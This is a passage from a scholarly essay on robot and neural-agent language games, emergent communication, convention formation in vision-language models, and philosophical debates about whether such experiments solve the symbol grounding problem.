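Because agents lose a point for each failure, an average reward of 0.80 means that 90% of games succeeded, and 0.71 means about 86%. These averages combine very different runs. In about 40% of the runs with two agents, the agents nearly always interpreted signals in the same way, and in another 40% they almost never did. All these pairs had looked equally successful before a third agent joined.

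Adding more agents did not by itself prevent successful misunderstandings. When four agents learned in two groups, playing only members of the other group, about half of the runs again ended this way. After the researchers let all four agents play each other, the average reward fell to 0.68.

The learning rule probably made these misunderstandings harder to repair. Agents stopped exploring at random after the first 5,000 games, and each had thousands of past rewards supporting its old habits. Populations that shared interpretations adapted to a newcomer under the same rule, so the hidden difference in interpretation also mattered. But agents that forgot old rewards or resumed exploring might have recovered better.

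This kind of misunderstanding could not arise in the same way between the Talking Heads, because each agent used a single lexicon for speaking and listening. The agents also saw the same scene and could point. Their misunderstandings came from different meanings that happened to fit the same object, and adding a third agent protects less against those. For example, twenty agents used "va" with rival meanings for 2,000 games.

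### Problems with neural agents

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) had already found a related problem with neural networks in *How Agents See Things*. Two networks played a referential game in which they communicated about photographs. They developed visual representations that matched each other almost perfectly but did not capture what kinds of objects the photographs showed. The networks could even communicate about images of random noise.

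These agents had the reverse of the "tisame" problem. They agreed with each other, but they weren't communicating about the things in the pictures, as a person would naturally assume. A coherence measure that only compares the agents with each other would give them a high score. To find out what they were communicating about, someone has to change the images and see which changes affect the messages.

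A message can also look meaningful without affecting the agent that receives it. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe and colleagues (2019) trained agents on simple games in which each agent's reward depended on both agents' actions. Each agent's messages predicted its own next action but had no effect on the other agent. A researcher can test for such an effect by replacing a message with a different one and checking whether the receiver's behaviour changes.

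Robot games also need this test if the hearer has other clues to the topic. When the topic is usually the most conspicuous object, a hearer can often find it without using the word. Vogt's observational game is the extreme case because the hearer was given the topic in advance.

### If meaning is use, is anything missing?

Steels does not consider it a defect if agents succeed in the game while attaching different meanings to a word, because the purpose of the game is to find the referent. Someone influenced by Wittgenstein could go further and argue that if a word's meaning is its use, two agents who always coordinate with "tisame" share its meaning. On this view, comparing the categories inside their programs would revive the idea that meaning is hidden behind a word's use.

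Steels's example of a traffic light makes this view attractive. A driver who cannot distinguish red from green can stop when the top light is on, and so stops when everyone else does. It would be strange to say that this driver does not know what a red light means. People's concepts probably differ in many such ways, so if sharing a meaning required identical categories, much ordinary conversation would be misunderstanding.

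But the use of a word also includes how people would use it in games they haven't played. If a town hung a traffic light upside down, the two kinds of driver would behave differently. Wittgenstein's example of the two nuts is similar, since only later use reveals the learner's mistake. The agents with different meanings for "tisame" would also disagree if someone moved the very light object to the left. A supporter of the use theory can accept that these agents differed all along in how they would use the word.

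The reply is strongest when no scene can reveal a difference between the agents' meanings. If everything on the lower half of a board is always on the left half too, and vice versa, one agent can use a word to mean "lower" and another can use it to mean "left" without their ever behaving differently. It then makes little practical difference whether we call this a shared meaning. But robots outside a laboratory can't count on objects always being arranged this way.

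A simple calculation shows how much a familiar set of scenes can hide. Suppose the speaker and hearer attach different meanings to a word in a share *m* of games, and these meanings pick out the same object in a share *q* of scenes. If every other game succeeds and the hearer is wrong whenever the meanings lead to different objects, then

communicative success = 1 − *m*(1 − *q*)

With *m* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.9, the agents succeed in 96% of games, although they misunderstand each other in 40%. If the researcher chooses scenes in which the rival meanings never fit the same object, *q* becomes 0 and success drops to 60%.

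### Designing a better test

Testing agents on new scenes helps show whether they share a meaning only if the scenes distinguish between the likely meanings. Loetzsch found a correlation of 0.61 between the width and height of objects in the robots' recordings, so another hundred scenes of the same kind would often fail to distinguish "wide" from "tall". A better test would include tall, narrow objects and short, wide ones. Researchers should also stop the agents from learning during the test, because agents that keep learning may correct a misunderstanding before it shows up in the results.

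The agents should play with new partners and in both roles, since two agents who have only played each other may have habits that no other agent can follow. Adding a third agent reveals the opposite uses of "x" even if the lights stay the same. But if all the agents have been using a word for the same object while giving it different meanings, only a new scene can reveal the difference.

With robots, a researcher can also inspect the categories directly. Different stored numbers do not prove a misunderstanding, as the agents that agreed on the tomato showed. A more useful test is to have each agent apply its own meaning for a word to a large set of scenes and count how often they choose the same object. This test also covers words the agents know but seldom use, which records of actual games would miss.

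A game cannot test whether agents share a meaning if its design rules out misunderstanding. Steels and colleagues point out that when a simulation gives learners the meaning along with the word, researchers cannot observe how words acquire several meanings or change meaning. High coherence in such a simulation comes partly from the design.

When one of the players is a person, researchers cannot inspect that player's categories. Kondylidis and colleagues suggest using a group of three agents to detect misunderstandings. They argue that if all three succeed with one another in every possible situation, they must share their interpretations. Testing every situation is practical with two lights and one switch, but a kitchen has too many, so researchers have to decide which misunderstandings would matter and build scenes that would expose them.

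## Do the results hold when agents learn their own representations?

A researcher who wants to build a scene that separates "wide" from "tall" has to know that the agents measure width and height. In most experiments so far, the researchers knew this because they had chosen the sensory channels themselves.

Neural networks can find useful features without such help. Some agents learn these features from their own recordings during the experiment. Others use a network trained beforehand on millions of images, and that network may already contain the categories the game is supposed to produce.

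### A game without a success signal

Tadahiro Taniguchi, Yoshinobu Hagiwara and their colleagues in Japan developed a game in which agents form their categories and their words together. They call it the *Metropolis-Hastings naming game*, after a standard statistical algorithm. Hagiwara, Furukawa and colleagues (2021), in *Multiagent Multimodal Categorization for Symbol Emergence*, describe a version for two agents that can see, hear and touch the same objects. Each agent has beliefs about which words go with which of its categories, and about how the objects in each category look, sound and feel. A round proceeds as follows:

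1. The speaker uses its own senses to put the object in one of its categories.
2. It picks a word at random, giving each word the probability that its beliefs assign to it for that category.
3. The hearer has also categorised the object and already has a word for it. It compares how well the two words fit its own category.
4. It accepts or rejects the speaker's word, with a probability that depends on this comparison.
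5. It adjusts its beliefs to the words it now uses, and the agents swap roles.

The probability that the hearer accepts the word is

min(1, *P*(*c* | new word) / *P*(*c* | current word))

Here *c* is the hearer's category for the object, and *P*(*c* | word) is the hearer's estimate of the probability that something with that name belongs to *c*.

Suppose the object is a mug, which the hearer currently calls "a". The hearer believes that 60% of the things called "a" belong to the mug's category, compared with 20% of the things called "b". If the speaker says "b", the hearer accepts with a probability of 0.2/0.6, or one third. If the hearer had been using "b" and the speaker said "a", the ratio would be 3, so the hearer would certainly accept.

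The agents know which object they are naming (joint attention) but get no feedback on whether a round succeeded, so this is an observational game in Vogt's terms.

The formula's advantage is that it combines both agents' evidence correctly. Suppose the speaker prefers "b" for the mug and says it 80% of the time. If the agents' beliefs stay fixed, a hearer using "a" switches to "b" in 0.8 × 1/3, or 27%, of rounds. A hearer using "b" switches back in 20% of rounds. In the long run, the hearer uses "b" about 57% of the time. Multiplying the two agents' preferences gives the same result: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for "b" and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for "a", a ratio of 4 to 3.

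This holds in general. Someone who could look inside both agents would give each word *w* a probability proportional to

*P*(*w*) × *P*(speaker's category | *w*) × *P*(hearer's category | *w*)

The speaker proposes words in proportion to the first two factors. The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm corrects for how often each word is proposed, which cancels those factors and leaves only the hearer's. The agents therefore choose words as if they had pooled their knowledge, although neither can access the other's categories. Hagiwara and colleagues point out that earlier language games had no such mathematical objective for the whole system.

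The proof concerns long-run behavior and assumes that both agents attend to the same object and that the speaker follows its beliefs. It does not guarantee that the agents' words will match human ones, or that a hearer can use a word to find an object.

Taniguchi has built a broader hypothesis, *collective predictive coding*, on this work. Predictive coding is the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its errors. Taniguchi extends this to groups, proposing that people settle on the words that best help all of them predict what they perceive. The naming game shows that a group could do this without anyone in charge, but only experiments with people can show whether they accept words in a similar way.

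### What agents gain from each other's words

Hagiwara and colleagues tested the game with recordings of 40 everyday objects that a robot had photographed, shaken and gripped. The two agents received different photographs and grips of each object, and sounds with different noise. The agents formed their own categories, but the researchers had first reduced each recording to a histogram of standard features, so the agents did not learn their own features.

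In some runs agent A lacked a sense too, but in the runs below it had all three. The table shows how well agent B's categories matched the real objects, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance:

| Agent B's senses | Rejecting every word | Playing the game | Accepting every word | One program with both agents' data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision, hearing and touch | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
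| Vision only | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Hearing only | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Touch only | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.49 |

When both agents had all their senses, the game gave them a shared vocabulary but did not improve their categories. Their agreement on words, corrected for chance, was 0.98, compared with 0 for agents that rejected every word. This comparison overstates the game's benefit, because agents that never communicate name their categories arbitrarily and could score 0 even if their categories were identical.

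B gained much more when it had only vision. Its score doubled from 0.37 to 0.74, almost matching a program that had both agents' data. This supports the culturalist view that words can shape categories. But B categorised each object partly by the word it had accepted for that object, so some of the improvement was A's knowledge reaching B through the word. A harder test would be to have B sort new objects without hearing their names.

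The hearer must also be able to refuse a word. Agents that accepted every word did much worse than agents that never communicated, because the speaker's random choices kept overriding what the hearer perceived.

In *Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding* (Zhang, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), the agents learned features too. They had to find words for emotions from recordings of actors speaking in eight emotional tones. One agent received recordings of men and the other of women. Each recording consisted of about 25,000 numbers describing facial movements, the voice and a simulated bodily state that varied in pleasantness and arousal. Each agent's neural network learned to compress these into nine numbers.

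When the agents played the game, their agreement on words was 0.51, compared with 0.01 without communication and 0.22 when they accepted every word. Scores for how well their categories matched the intended emotions also rose, from 0.28 to 0.41 for one agent and from 0.21 to 0.35 for the other. These results are much weaker than those for the 40 objects.

Zhang and colleagues then gave agent B a different body. In one version, happiness put B in a bodily state close to the one for sadness, and agreement was still 0.49. In two others, they reduced B's sense of either pleasantness or arousal to a quarter of its normal strength, and agreement fell to 0.39. The agents therefore did not need identical bodies to share words. The paper also suggests that bodily differences can help agents form richer categories, but the agreement scores do not support this, since no mismatched pair agreed more than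 the matched pair.

The bodily signals were also unrealistically informative. For each recording, the researchers generated a signal around a fixed point for the emotion the actor was supposed to express. The agents never received the emotion labels directly, but the signals carried much of the same information. Without the signals, the agents' categories matched the intended emotions only weakly, with scores of about 0.2. The study is better evidence that agents can coordinate their words than that they could discover emotions from real bodily signals.

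The game also had little effect on how the agents perceived the recordings. A measure of how similarly their networks arranged the recordings was 0.18 without communication and 0.22 with it, not a significant difference. This is consistent with the colour experiments of Steels and Belpaeme, where agents learned shared categories but the underlying colour space never changed. In both cases, language affected how agents grouped what they perceived.

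### When a network already has the categories

Suppose two agents are copies of a network trained on millions of captioned photographs. If both see a frog, both will call it "frog", because they learned the word from the same captions. They will succeed in their first game without having learned anything from each other, so a high success rate doesn't show what the game contributed.

Using invented words removes part of this problem. In *Lexical Consensus*, Vera (2026) taught agents words from Lewis Carroll, such as "slithy", "mimsy" and "vorpal", for pictures of animals and vehicles. The agents perceived the pictures through DINOv2, a network pretrained on images without captions, which Vera kept unchanged. In the simplest version, an agent averaged the network's output for a few examples of each word, then gave a new picture the word whose average was closest.

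After five examples per word, an agent named new pictures of frogs, horses and ships correctly 98% of the time. But the network's outputs already separated these three kinds of picture, so the agent may only have attached labels to existing groups.

To find out how much depended on those groups, Vera also taught words that covered two kinds of thing at once. The agents chose among three words, so guessing would be right a third of the time:

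| What each word covered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One kind of thing | 94% |
| Two similar kinds | 85% |
| Two moderately different kinds | 65% |
| Two very different kinds | 53% |

The last result, 53%, is still well above chance, though Vera describes it as approaching chance. Two other learning methods gave nearly the same results, so the pattern did not depend on averaging.

"Similar" could mean that the network represents two things alike or that they are related in meaning. Vera separated these possibilities with 100 pairs of categories, using a lexical database to measure relatedness. Accuracy was about 88% for pairs the network placed close together and 82% for pairs it placed far apart, whether or not they were related in meaning. The pretrained network therefore strongly influenced which words the agents could learn easily. In another control, Vera replaced the network's outputs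 with random numbers, and accuracy fell to 30%.

The experiment with several agents shows that a game may add little to what agents have already learned. Each agent learned the same words from different pictures. Without any communication, all the agents chose the same word for 93% of new pictures, and when at least 70% of them agreed on a word, it was correct 98% of the time. Feedback raised these figures to 98% and 100%. Vera attributes the early agreement mainly to the shared network, although the agents had also learned the words from the same teacher.

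Feedback did not bring the agents' internal representations closer together either. When Vera added a small adjustable layer to each agent, random feedback made the layers' outputs more alike than genuine feedback did.

Steels and Belpaeme's individual learners formed clearly different categories, and their culturalist agents had to overcome such differences. Copies of one network don't have this problem because they start with the same perception. To test whether communication coordinates categories, researchers need agents that disagree at first. Vera suggests using words for moderately different kinds of thing, since agents that learn such words separately make many more mistakes. Researchers could also give the agents different networks.

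### Language models naming alien objects

Experiments can instead use objects that nobody has named. In *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models*, Sendra-Arranz, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2026) imagine robots that explore the ocean of Jupiter's moon Europa and find things that no language has a word for. In their simulation, up to 20 agents named up to ten computer-generated pictures of alien creatures, rocks and artefacts.

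Each agent used CLIP, a network trained on about 400 million pairs of images and texts, to process the pictures. It stored its words in a private memory and used the language model gpt-oss:20b to choose its actions. The speaker chose a picture and a word for it. The hearer saw the same picture but not the word, and produced its own word. The round succeeded if the two words matched. Afterwards, each agent learned the other's word and could adopt it. An agent's confidence in its word rose by 0.25 after a success and fell by 0.20 after a failure.

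There were 91,125 possible words, so agents were very unlikely to match by luck. In one run with five agents and five pictures, the first success came in round 35 and the last failure in round 165. Averaged over 20 runs per condition, two agents with three pictures reached 95% agreement in 16 rounds, while 20 agents with ten pictures took 4,572.

The agents clearly built a shared vocabulary, since they could not have started with these words. The result is weaker evidence about perception, because all the agents used the same unchanged copy of CLIP and saw the same picture files, so the speaker and hearer always got identical measurements. No agent had to recognise an object from a new angle, as the QRIO robots did, or work out which object a word referred to. The task was therefore close to the naming games in which the programmer supplies the objects' identities.

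The language model's contribution is also unclear. Its instructions stated that all agents had to converge on a shared vocabulary and recommended an order in which to use their tools. Comparing these agents with ones that follow the minimal naming game's simple rules would show whether the language model helped them reach agreement.

The pictures weren't completely free of human categories either, because CLIP linked them to English words such as "rock" and "creature". Sendra-Arranz and colleagues regard these links as an advantage, because a human operator could get some idea of what an alien word means. This would be useful on a real mission, but the links also mean that people's descriptions had shaped how the agents saw things from the start. The researchers name tests in real environments as the next step.

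### Do vision-language models form conventions?

Measuring change over time is another way to separate the effects of a game from those of pretraining. Pretraining is the same in the first round and the last, so any improvement must come from something that happened in between. Psychologists have long studied such changes in *repeated reference games*, in which a director describes one of several hard-to-name pictures and a matcher tries to pick it out. The same pictures, often tangrams (abstract figures made from geometric pieces), return in later rounds.

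A person may begin with a long description of a tangram figure's head and legs and end with "the ice skater". Psychologists call this convergence *lexical entrainment* and the temporary agreement between partners a *conceptual pact*. *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025) examined whether descriptions get shorter simply because people tire of typing. In 151 pairs, speakers shortened their descriptions selectively for tangrams they had already discussed, which tiredness would not explain.

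Vision-language models, which process both images and text, have had mixed results in these games. According to *TRACE* (2026), Zhao and Conwell tested five such models in 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Human pairs' accuracy rose from 78% to 96% over six rounds, but pairs of models did not form comparable conventions.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, compared people with GPT-5.2 in every combination of roles. The director described 12 baskets in order, and the matcher had to find them among 16. The partners could exchange as many typed messages as they liked, and they repeated the task four times. The table gives the average change from one round to the next:

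| Director | Matcher | Number of pairs | Accuracy, in percentage points | Words used in descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 32 | +4.0 | −36.6 |
| Human | AI | 22 | −1.1 | −32.0 |
| AI | Human | 17 | −15.3 | −37.3 |
| AI | AI | 18 | −5.3 | −1.8 |

The change in accuracy for human directors with AI matchers and the change in words for AI pairs were not statistically significant.

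In pairs with an AI director and a human matcher, descriptions shrank as quickly as in human pairs, but accuracy fell steeply and the pairs reused a smaller share of words from earlier rounds. "The ice skater" works as a short name because the partner remembers the longer description it came from, and a new short description lacks that advantage. The researchers had instructed the model to be concise, which may explain why its descriptions became shorter without becoming shared names. Measuring only length would have wrongly suggested that these pairs had formed a convention.

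Zeng and colleagues turned off the model's extended reasoning to keep its replies quick, so the results may understate what it could do. They also describe a study by Jones and colleagues (2026) in which pairs of AI models did improve over 50 rounds and used words more consistently. Those partners swapped roles and learned after each choice whether it was right, which may have helped. Mixed pairs of people and models performed poorly, perhaps because the models relied on habits that they shared with each other but not with people.

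Training can improve the models' behaviour. Hua and Artzi (2024) found that models were nearly as good as people at listening but struggled to shorten their descriptions when speaking. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) reports that further training on examples from human conversations made language models much better at forming conventions, even though the training did not use the reference game. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) instead uses simulated games between a speaker model and a listener model. Such training makes later tests harder to interpret, because a model may have learned a general habit of shortening phrases instead of keeping track of what a particular partner understands.

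Public test materials are another source of contamination. Bingham (2026), in *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data*, built a matcher that searches the web for images that fit a description and compares them with the tangrams. The tangrams are also online, so a search may return the test figure itself. Bingham therefore tested the system again after removing images that closely resembled tangrams. Even with those images included, the matcher's first choice was right only about 42% of the time, compared with 77 to 80% for people at a similar stage.

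### What does a good score measure?

Models can also succeed at a task without using the ability it is supposed to test. *Visually Grounded Language Learning* (Suglia, Konstas and Lemon, 2023) gives the example of a well-known dataset of questions about images. In the dataset's first version, a model could answer many of the questions from their wording alone, so a good score did not show that the model had used the images.

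Schlangen argues in *Dialogue Games for Benchmarking Language Understanding* (2023) that this kind of problem arises because researchers seldom say what they mean by understanding. They choose a task that seems to require it and treat the score as a measure of it. This works better for people than for programs, which have no background of everyday language use. When a student takes a language test, everyone already knows that the student uses language in daily life, so the test only has to measure a specialised part of that ability.

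Schlangen's alternative is to use *dialogue games*, in which players pursue a set goal mainly by using language. Before choosing a game, researchers should state which abilities they think make up understanding. In his theory, these include knowledge of the language and the world, and a changing picture of the situation, the conversation and the other person. An agent keeps this knowledge up to date by processing language as it arrives, learning, connecting words with what it perceives, and checking that its partner has understood.

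A game's rules determine which of these abilities it tests. In the alien-object game, the hearer already sees the topic and never has to interpret the speaker's word, so a good score shows that agents can adopt a common label, but not that they can use it to find something. The basket game requires the matcher to connect descriptions with pictures, and free conversation lets both partners repair misunderstandings. If a model fails, researchers need other tests to find out whether the problem is its vision or how it tracks the conversation.

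Schlangen acknowledges that a game can be too simple to test what matters. His example is SHRDLU, a program from around 1970 that discussed and moved blocks in a simulated world. It seemed to understand its instructions, but critics objected that nothing in its world required real understanding. Stating a theory would not have made that world richer, but it might have made the missing abilities easier to notice.

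Another objection is that a researcher's theory of understanding may be wrong. Someone who thinks that meaning is use might see no reason to expect a competent program to contain a separate representation of the situation or the partner. Schlangen predicts that programs that understand situated language will contain something like these representations, but does not require engineers to build them in. Researchers can check, for example, whether a program's internal states encode what the two speakers have already agreed on. A program that played many different games well without any such representations would count against Schlangen's theory.

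## Do these experiments solve the symbol grounding problem?

Two researchers who ran language games on robots have said yes. Vogt said that one experiment solved the symbol grounding problem, and Steels said that the problem as a whole has been solved.

In 2001, Vogt concluded that his two Lego robots had solved the problem in their setup, an arena with four lamps. His argument depends on how he defines a symbol. For Harnad, a symbol is a name that a program manipulates by its shape, so something else has to connect it to the world. Vogt adopted a definition from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, in which a symbol consists of a form (such as the word "tyfo"), a meaning and the object it refers to. Such a symbol is grounded by definition, because the object is one of its parts. The robots only have to construct the relation between the three parts, and Vogt argues that they do this whenever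 a guessing game succeeds.

Harnad had also required a robot to identify an object, which means finding something that stays the same each time the object appears. The robots' categories did not meet this requirement, because a lamp looked different from different positions and each robot formed many categories for it. Words were more stable. In one run, "tyfo" clearly became the main name for a lamp, although the robots continued to use several competing categories with it. Vogt infers that communication helps to solve the grounding problem, but his definition makes that conclusion easy to reach. The experiments show that the robots linked words, categories and lamps, and leave open whether such links are all that Harnad was asking for.

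### Steels's argument

In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what’s next?*, Steels (2008) makes the broader claim that researchers now understand how a group of agents can create grounded symbols for themselves. He begins with Shakey, a mobile robot of the early 1970s that could obey an instruction to go to the next room and approach the big pyramid in the corner. Shakey had to perceive the room, interpret the sentence and plan a route, so its words were connected to the world. But its programmers had decided what counted as "big" and as a "pyramid". Steels accepts that critics such as Searle had a point, since the meanings came from people. For him, the important question is therefore whether a robot can connect words to the world by itself.

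This standard also excludes robots that learn from labelled examples, because a person still chooses the examples and supplies a human language with its existing categories. By this reasoning, no acquisition experiment can solve the problem, including the one in which AIBO learned the word "ball" from a person, and only formation experiments qualify.

Steels then distinguishes two meanings of "symbol". A *c-symbol* (the c stands for computer science) is a data structure. In the programming language LISP, for example, it is an address in memory that leads to a name and perhaps a value. An *m-symbol* has meaning for its user. A program can contain hundreds of thousands of c-symbols without any m-symbols, so we cannot tell from the programming language whether a robot's words have meaning.

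To show what meaning involves, Steels discusses a drawing of a double-decker bus by a four-year-old girl, Monica. She put the conductor in the middle, holding a ticket machine that made a loud "ping". She drew many windows and wheels without caring about the exact number, and made the windows bigger towards the front, probably because she liked to sit there. She drew what was important to her about the bus. Steels says the grounding problem is solved only if we understand, at least in principle, how an agent comes to choose such meanings.

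In Steels's view, a distinction can become meaningful only when an agent has a task to carry out in some environment. A language game provides that task, and the agents then develop categories and words that nobody gave them. His "objective test" of whether they have done this is that their success in the game rises from chance to almost 100%.

A high score doesn't show that agents made their own symbols, because Spranger's tutors nearly always understood each other using words and categories that he had programmed. Steels's argument depends on whether agents made their symbols or were given them, so the better evidence for it is how little the agents started with.

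### How much may the designers supply?

In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005), Taddeo and Floridi turned the demand for independence into a strict rule, the *zero semantic commitment condition*. A solution may not assume that the agent has built-in meanings, and nobody who already understands the symbols may supply meanings from outside. The agent may have sensors, motors, memory and learning procedures, as long as none of these already involves meaning. They examined eight proposed solutions, including Harnad's and Vogt's, and concluded that all of them broke the rule.

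Part of their case against Vogt is weak. They say robots in a guessing game only share symbols that are already grounded, and compare the game to adding more people who are trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary. But Vogt's robots could detect the lamps, and the dictionary's readers have nothing comparable. Their stronger objection is that Peirce's definition presupposes the ability Vogt needs to explain, because signs have meaning only for someone who can interpret them. They also quote a 2002 article in which Vogt assumes that robots that can construct such symbols use them meaningfully.

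Taddeo and Floridi do not go through a language game piece by piece, but their reasoning about other systems suggests how each part would fare:

| Part of the game | Where it comes from | Does it meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory channels | The designers | Unclear |
| Script | The designers | Mostly, except for signals with a fixed meaning |
| Goal | The designers | No |
| Success signal | A rule the designers wrote | No |
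| Words and categories | The agents | Yes, if they start with none |

The condition clearly allows a camera. A sensory channel for width is more doubtful, because the designer decided width was worth measuring, and Taddeo and Floridi count built-in feature detectors as meaning supplied by the designer. Sendra-Arranz and colleagues gave their agents much more help, since the agents saw everything through the pretrained network CLIP.

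The condition allows the script to include turn-taking, which is only a procedure. But the script also makes the hearer treat a pointing gesture as picking out the topic, so the gesture has a meaning before the agents have any words.

The goal and the success signal are the biggest obstacles to solving the symbol grounding problem with these experiments. Taddeo and Floridi reject CLARION, a learning program by Ron Sun, as a solution because the programmer had set its tasks, goals, rewards and punishments. The designers of a language game also decide that the agents should pick the same object and that a word's score should rise when they do. The agents never choose what counts as success, even when the speaker, rather than a separate program, checks the hearer's choice.

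Steels expressed a similar worry in 2001. If a designer has to determine the feedback and prepare the examples, he wrote, "then we are missing something fundamental". He can answer that nobody in a game tells an agent whether its category is correct. The agent finds out only whether its partner chose the right object, and has to work out what to change. But the designers still choose the scenes, and Steels points out that they can make the robots develop very fine categories of blue by showing them only blue samples.

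In *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (first published in 2015), the philosopher Vincent Müller argues that nothing could satisfy the condition. An agent needs at least some goal before its symbols can mean anything, and the condition seems to rule out both inborn goals and goals that come from others. Children have both, and they learn words from people who already know the language. Taddeo and Floridi accept such help for humans because a language and a community of speakers already exist. They want an explanation of how meaning could arise where there was none. Their condition therefore tests theories about the origin of meaning, but is much less useful for deciding whether a particular speaker's words mean something.

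### Meaning without a goal

Taddeo and Floridi (2007), in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*, proposed a design that they believe satisfies their own condition. Their imaginary robot moves around a laboratory and has light sensors on its sides. One part of its program acts and perceives, and another part assigns symbols:

1. The robot does something, such as turning left, and this puts the acting part into a particular internal state.
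2. The naming part reads this state in less detail, so it may not distinguish a left turn from a right turn.
3. It attaches an arbitrary symbol to the state and stores the pair.
4. When a similar state occurs again, it uses the same symbol.

If *e* is the robot's interaction with its environment, the internal state is *f*(*e*) and the symbol is *g*(*f*(*e*)). The symbol's meaning is the internal state, regardless of what the robot was trying to do when it turned. Robots play guessing games only later, to share symbols that each has already grounded, whereas in Steels's experiments grounding and communication develop together.

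The robot must also learn to pair states with symbols consistently. Taddeo and Floridi propose that it could do so by strengthening the pairs it uses most often, and that evolution could favour robots that learn this way. In their scenario, some parts of the environment give such robots more energy. The robots only adapt to their surroundings, so no one has taught them any meanings. Taddeo and Floridi had rejected Sun's appeal to evolution because the programmer chose which agents counted as fit. Their version replaces a single standard for the whole population with local conditions, but in a simulation a programmer still has to set those conditions by deciding where the energy goes.

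Müller argues that if the robot is succeeding at something, it has a goal and breaks the rule, but if it has no goal, there is no more reason to attribute meaning to its symbols than to a sunflower's turning towards the sun.

The robot's symbols also can't be wrong. If dust covers its light sensors in a bright room, the robot enters its "dark" state and produces the corresponding symbol. This isn't a mistake, because the symbol means only that the robot is in that state. It is also unclear why the robot needs the symbol at this stage. Taddeo and Floridi give symbols a practical use only when the robots begin to communicate, for instance about predators.

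Language games do better at explaining how a word can be used incorrectly. A word in the game has a clear purpose, to direct the hearer to an object, so the game fails if the hearer takes "red" to mean a green block. That purpose makes incorrect use possible, but it also violates Taddeo and Floridi's condition.

### What do the robots have to lose?

A different objection is that the robots have no stake in the games, so their words mean something only to the experimenters. Müller asks for whom communicative success is a success, since people defined it and adjusted the programs to produce it. He also cites Ezequiel Di Paolo and colleagues, who argue that such systems have no desires because they have no life to lose.

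In the discussion printed with Steels's chapter, Friedemann Pulvermüller asked what agents gain by using words in the same way. Steels replied that their communication would otherwise fail. This explains why agents that need to communicate should align their words, but not why communication should matter to them.

Steels's own account of meaning makes the objection hard to dismiss. He writes that something is meaningful if it is important in some way, such as for survival, work or social relations. Colour differences between mushrooms are meaningful to him if they help him avoid the poisonous ones, but a robot that confuses two shades of blue comes to no harm.

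One reply is that meaning depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. Steels uses this argument against Searle, who thought that biology produces the mind's capacity to be about things, as it produces lactation. Steels points out that money kept working when the euro replaced the franc and the Deutschmark, because it depends on agreements and institutions and not on particular coins. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only living tissue can produce meaning. It is less effective against Di Paolo, who objects to the robots' organisation because nothing they do in the game helps to keep them running.

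Steels could also say that a distinction matters to an agent if the agent needs it for its task. The robots that saw only blue samples needed finer categories of blue and developed them. On this view, a word can matter within a game even if the agent has nothing else to gain. People also play games with arbitrary goals, and "checkmate" has a meaning in chess even if no one has bet on the result. The critic will answer that chess players care about winning.

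A more direct reply would be to use agents that can be harmed by their mistakes. In *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Cangelosi (2011) describes one of his earlier simulations, in which agents searched for mushrooms to eat. Edible mushrooms improved their chances of surviving and reproducing, and toadstools reduced them. The agents learned to tell the two apart and evolved a shared vocabulary. Their words were therefore connected to survival, but only in a simulation whose rules made toadstools harmful.

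A physical version would be harder to dismiss, because a robot with an empty battery actually stops. Steels and Vogt's 1997 arena contained a charging station, but a word's score depended on the outcome of the game, not on whether a robot recharged. An experiment could connect the two by making robots rely on each other's words to find energy. The simulated bodily signals in Zhang and colleagues' emotion experiment did not give the agents such a need, because an unpleasant signal had no consequences for them.

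Taddeo and Floridi object that the robots' goals come from outside, while Di Paolo objects that these goals do not matter enough to the robots. Giving robots a need for energy would help to answer Di Paolo, but it would not satisfy Taddeo and Floridi, since the designers would have chosen the need. Designers can hardly answer both objections at once unless they can create a robot that develops its own needs.

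### Three questions about a robot's word

People who disagree about whether robots have solved the grounding problem are often answering different questions:

| Question about a word | Can a language game answer it? |
|---|---|
| Is it reliably linked to something in the world? | Yes, if the scenes are varied enough |
| Did the agent make the link itself? | Partly, if researchers change what the agent receives |
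| Does it mean anything to the agent? | No |

The answers can differ for the same word. Shakey's word "pyramid" was linked to pyramids, but its programmers had made the link. A robot might also invent a word by itself but apply it unreliably because the light keeps changing. A child who learns "red" from its parents did not invent the word or decide where red ends and orange begins, but "red" still means something to the child. A word can therefore be meaningful to its user even if the user has less independence than Taddeo and Floridi require.

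Games are a good test of whether the link between a word and what it refers to is reliable, because the hearer has to use the word to find something. To test whether the agents made the link themselves, researchers can place identical agents in different surroundings. If the agents that see only blue samples develop finer categories of blue than the others, the designers can't have built those categories in. Researchers can also take away one form of help at a time, as Steels did when he moved from simulated shapes to cameras. But the designers always supply something, so researchers can list what the agents did and did not create, but can't give a simple yes or no.

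A robot's score in a language game cannot show whether words mean anything to it, because two robots could play equally well even if words meant something to only one of them. Researchers could observe whether a robot's words help it to recharge, but they would need a theory of meaning to decide whether this is enough to make the words meaningful to the robot.

Müller similarly distinguishes an easy grounding problem from a hard one, following David Chalmers's distinction between two problems of consciousness. The easy problem is to explain and reproduce what meaning enables people to do. The hard problem is to explain how physical processes give rise to meaning at all, including, in Müller's view, the experience of understanding. He lists Steels's work as an answer to the easy problem, says evolutionary robotics does not address the hard one, and recommends working on the easy one.

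Harnad likewise accepted that his behavioural test would not guarantee subjective meaning. In the title of a 2007 paper, which Müller cites, Harnad and a colleague advise researchers to "scale up to the robotic Turing test" before they worry about feeling. A robot would pass that test if its abilities in the world, as well as in conversation, were indistinguishable from a person's. Robots that can name lamps or colour samples are very far from passing it, whether or not they feel anything.

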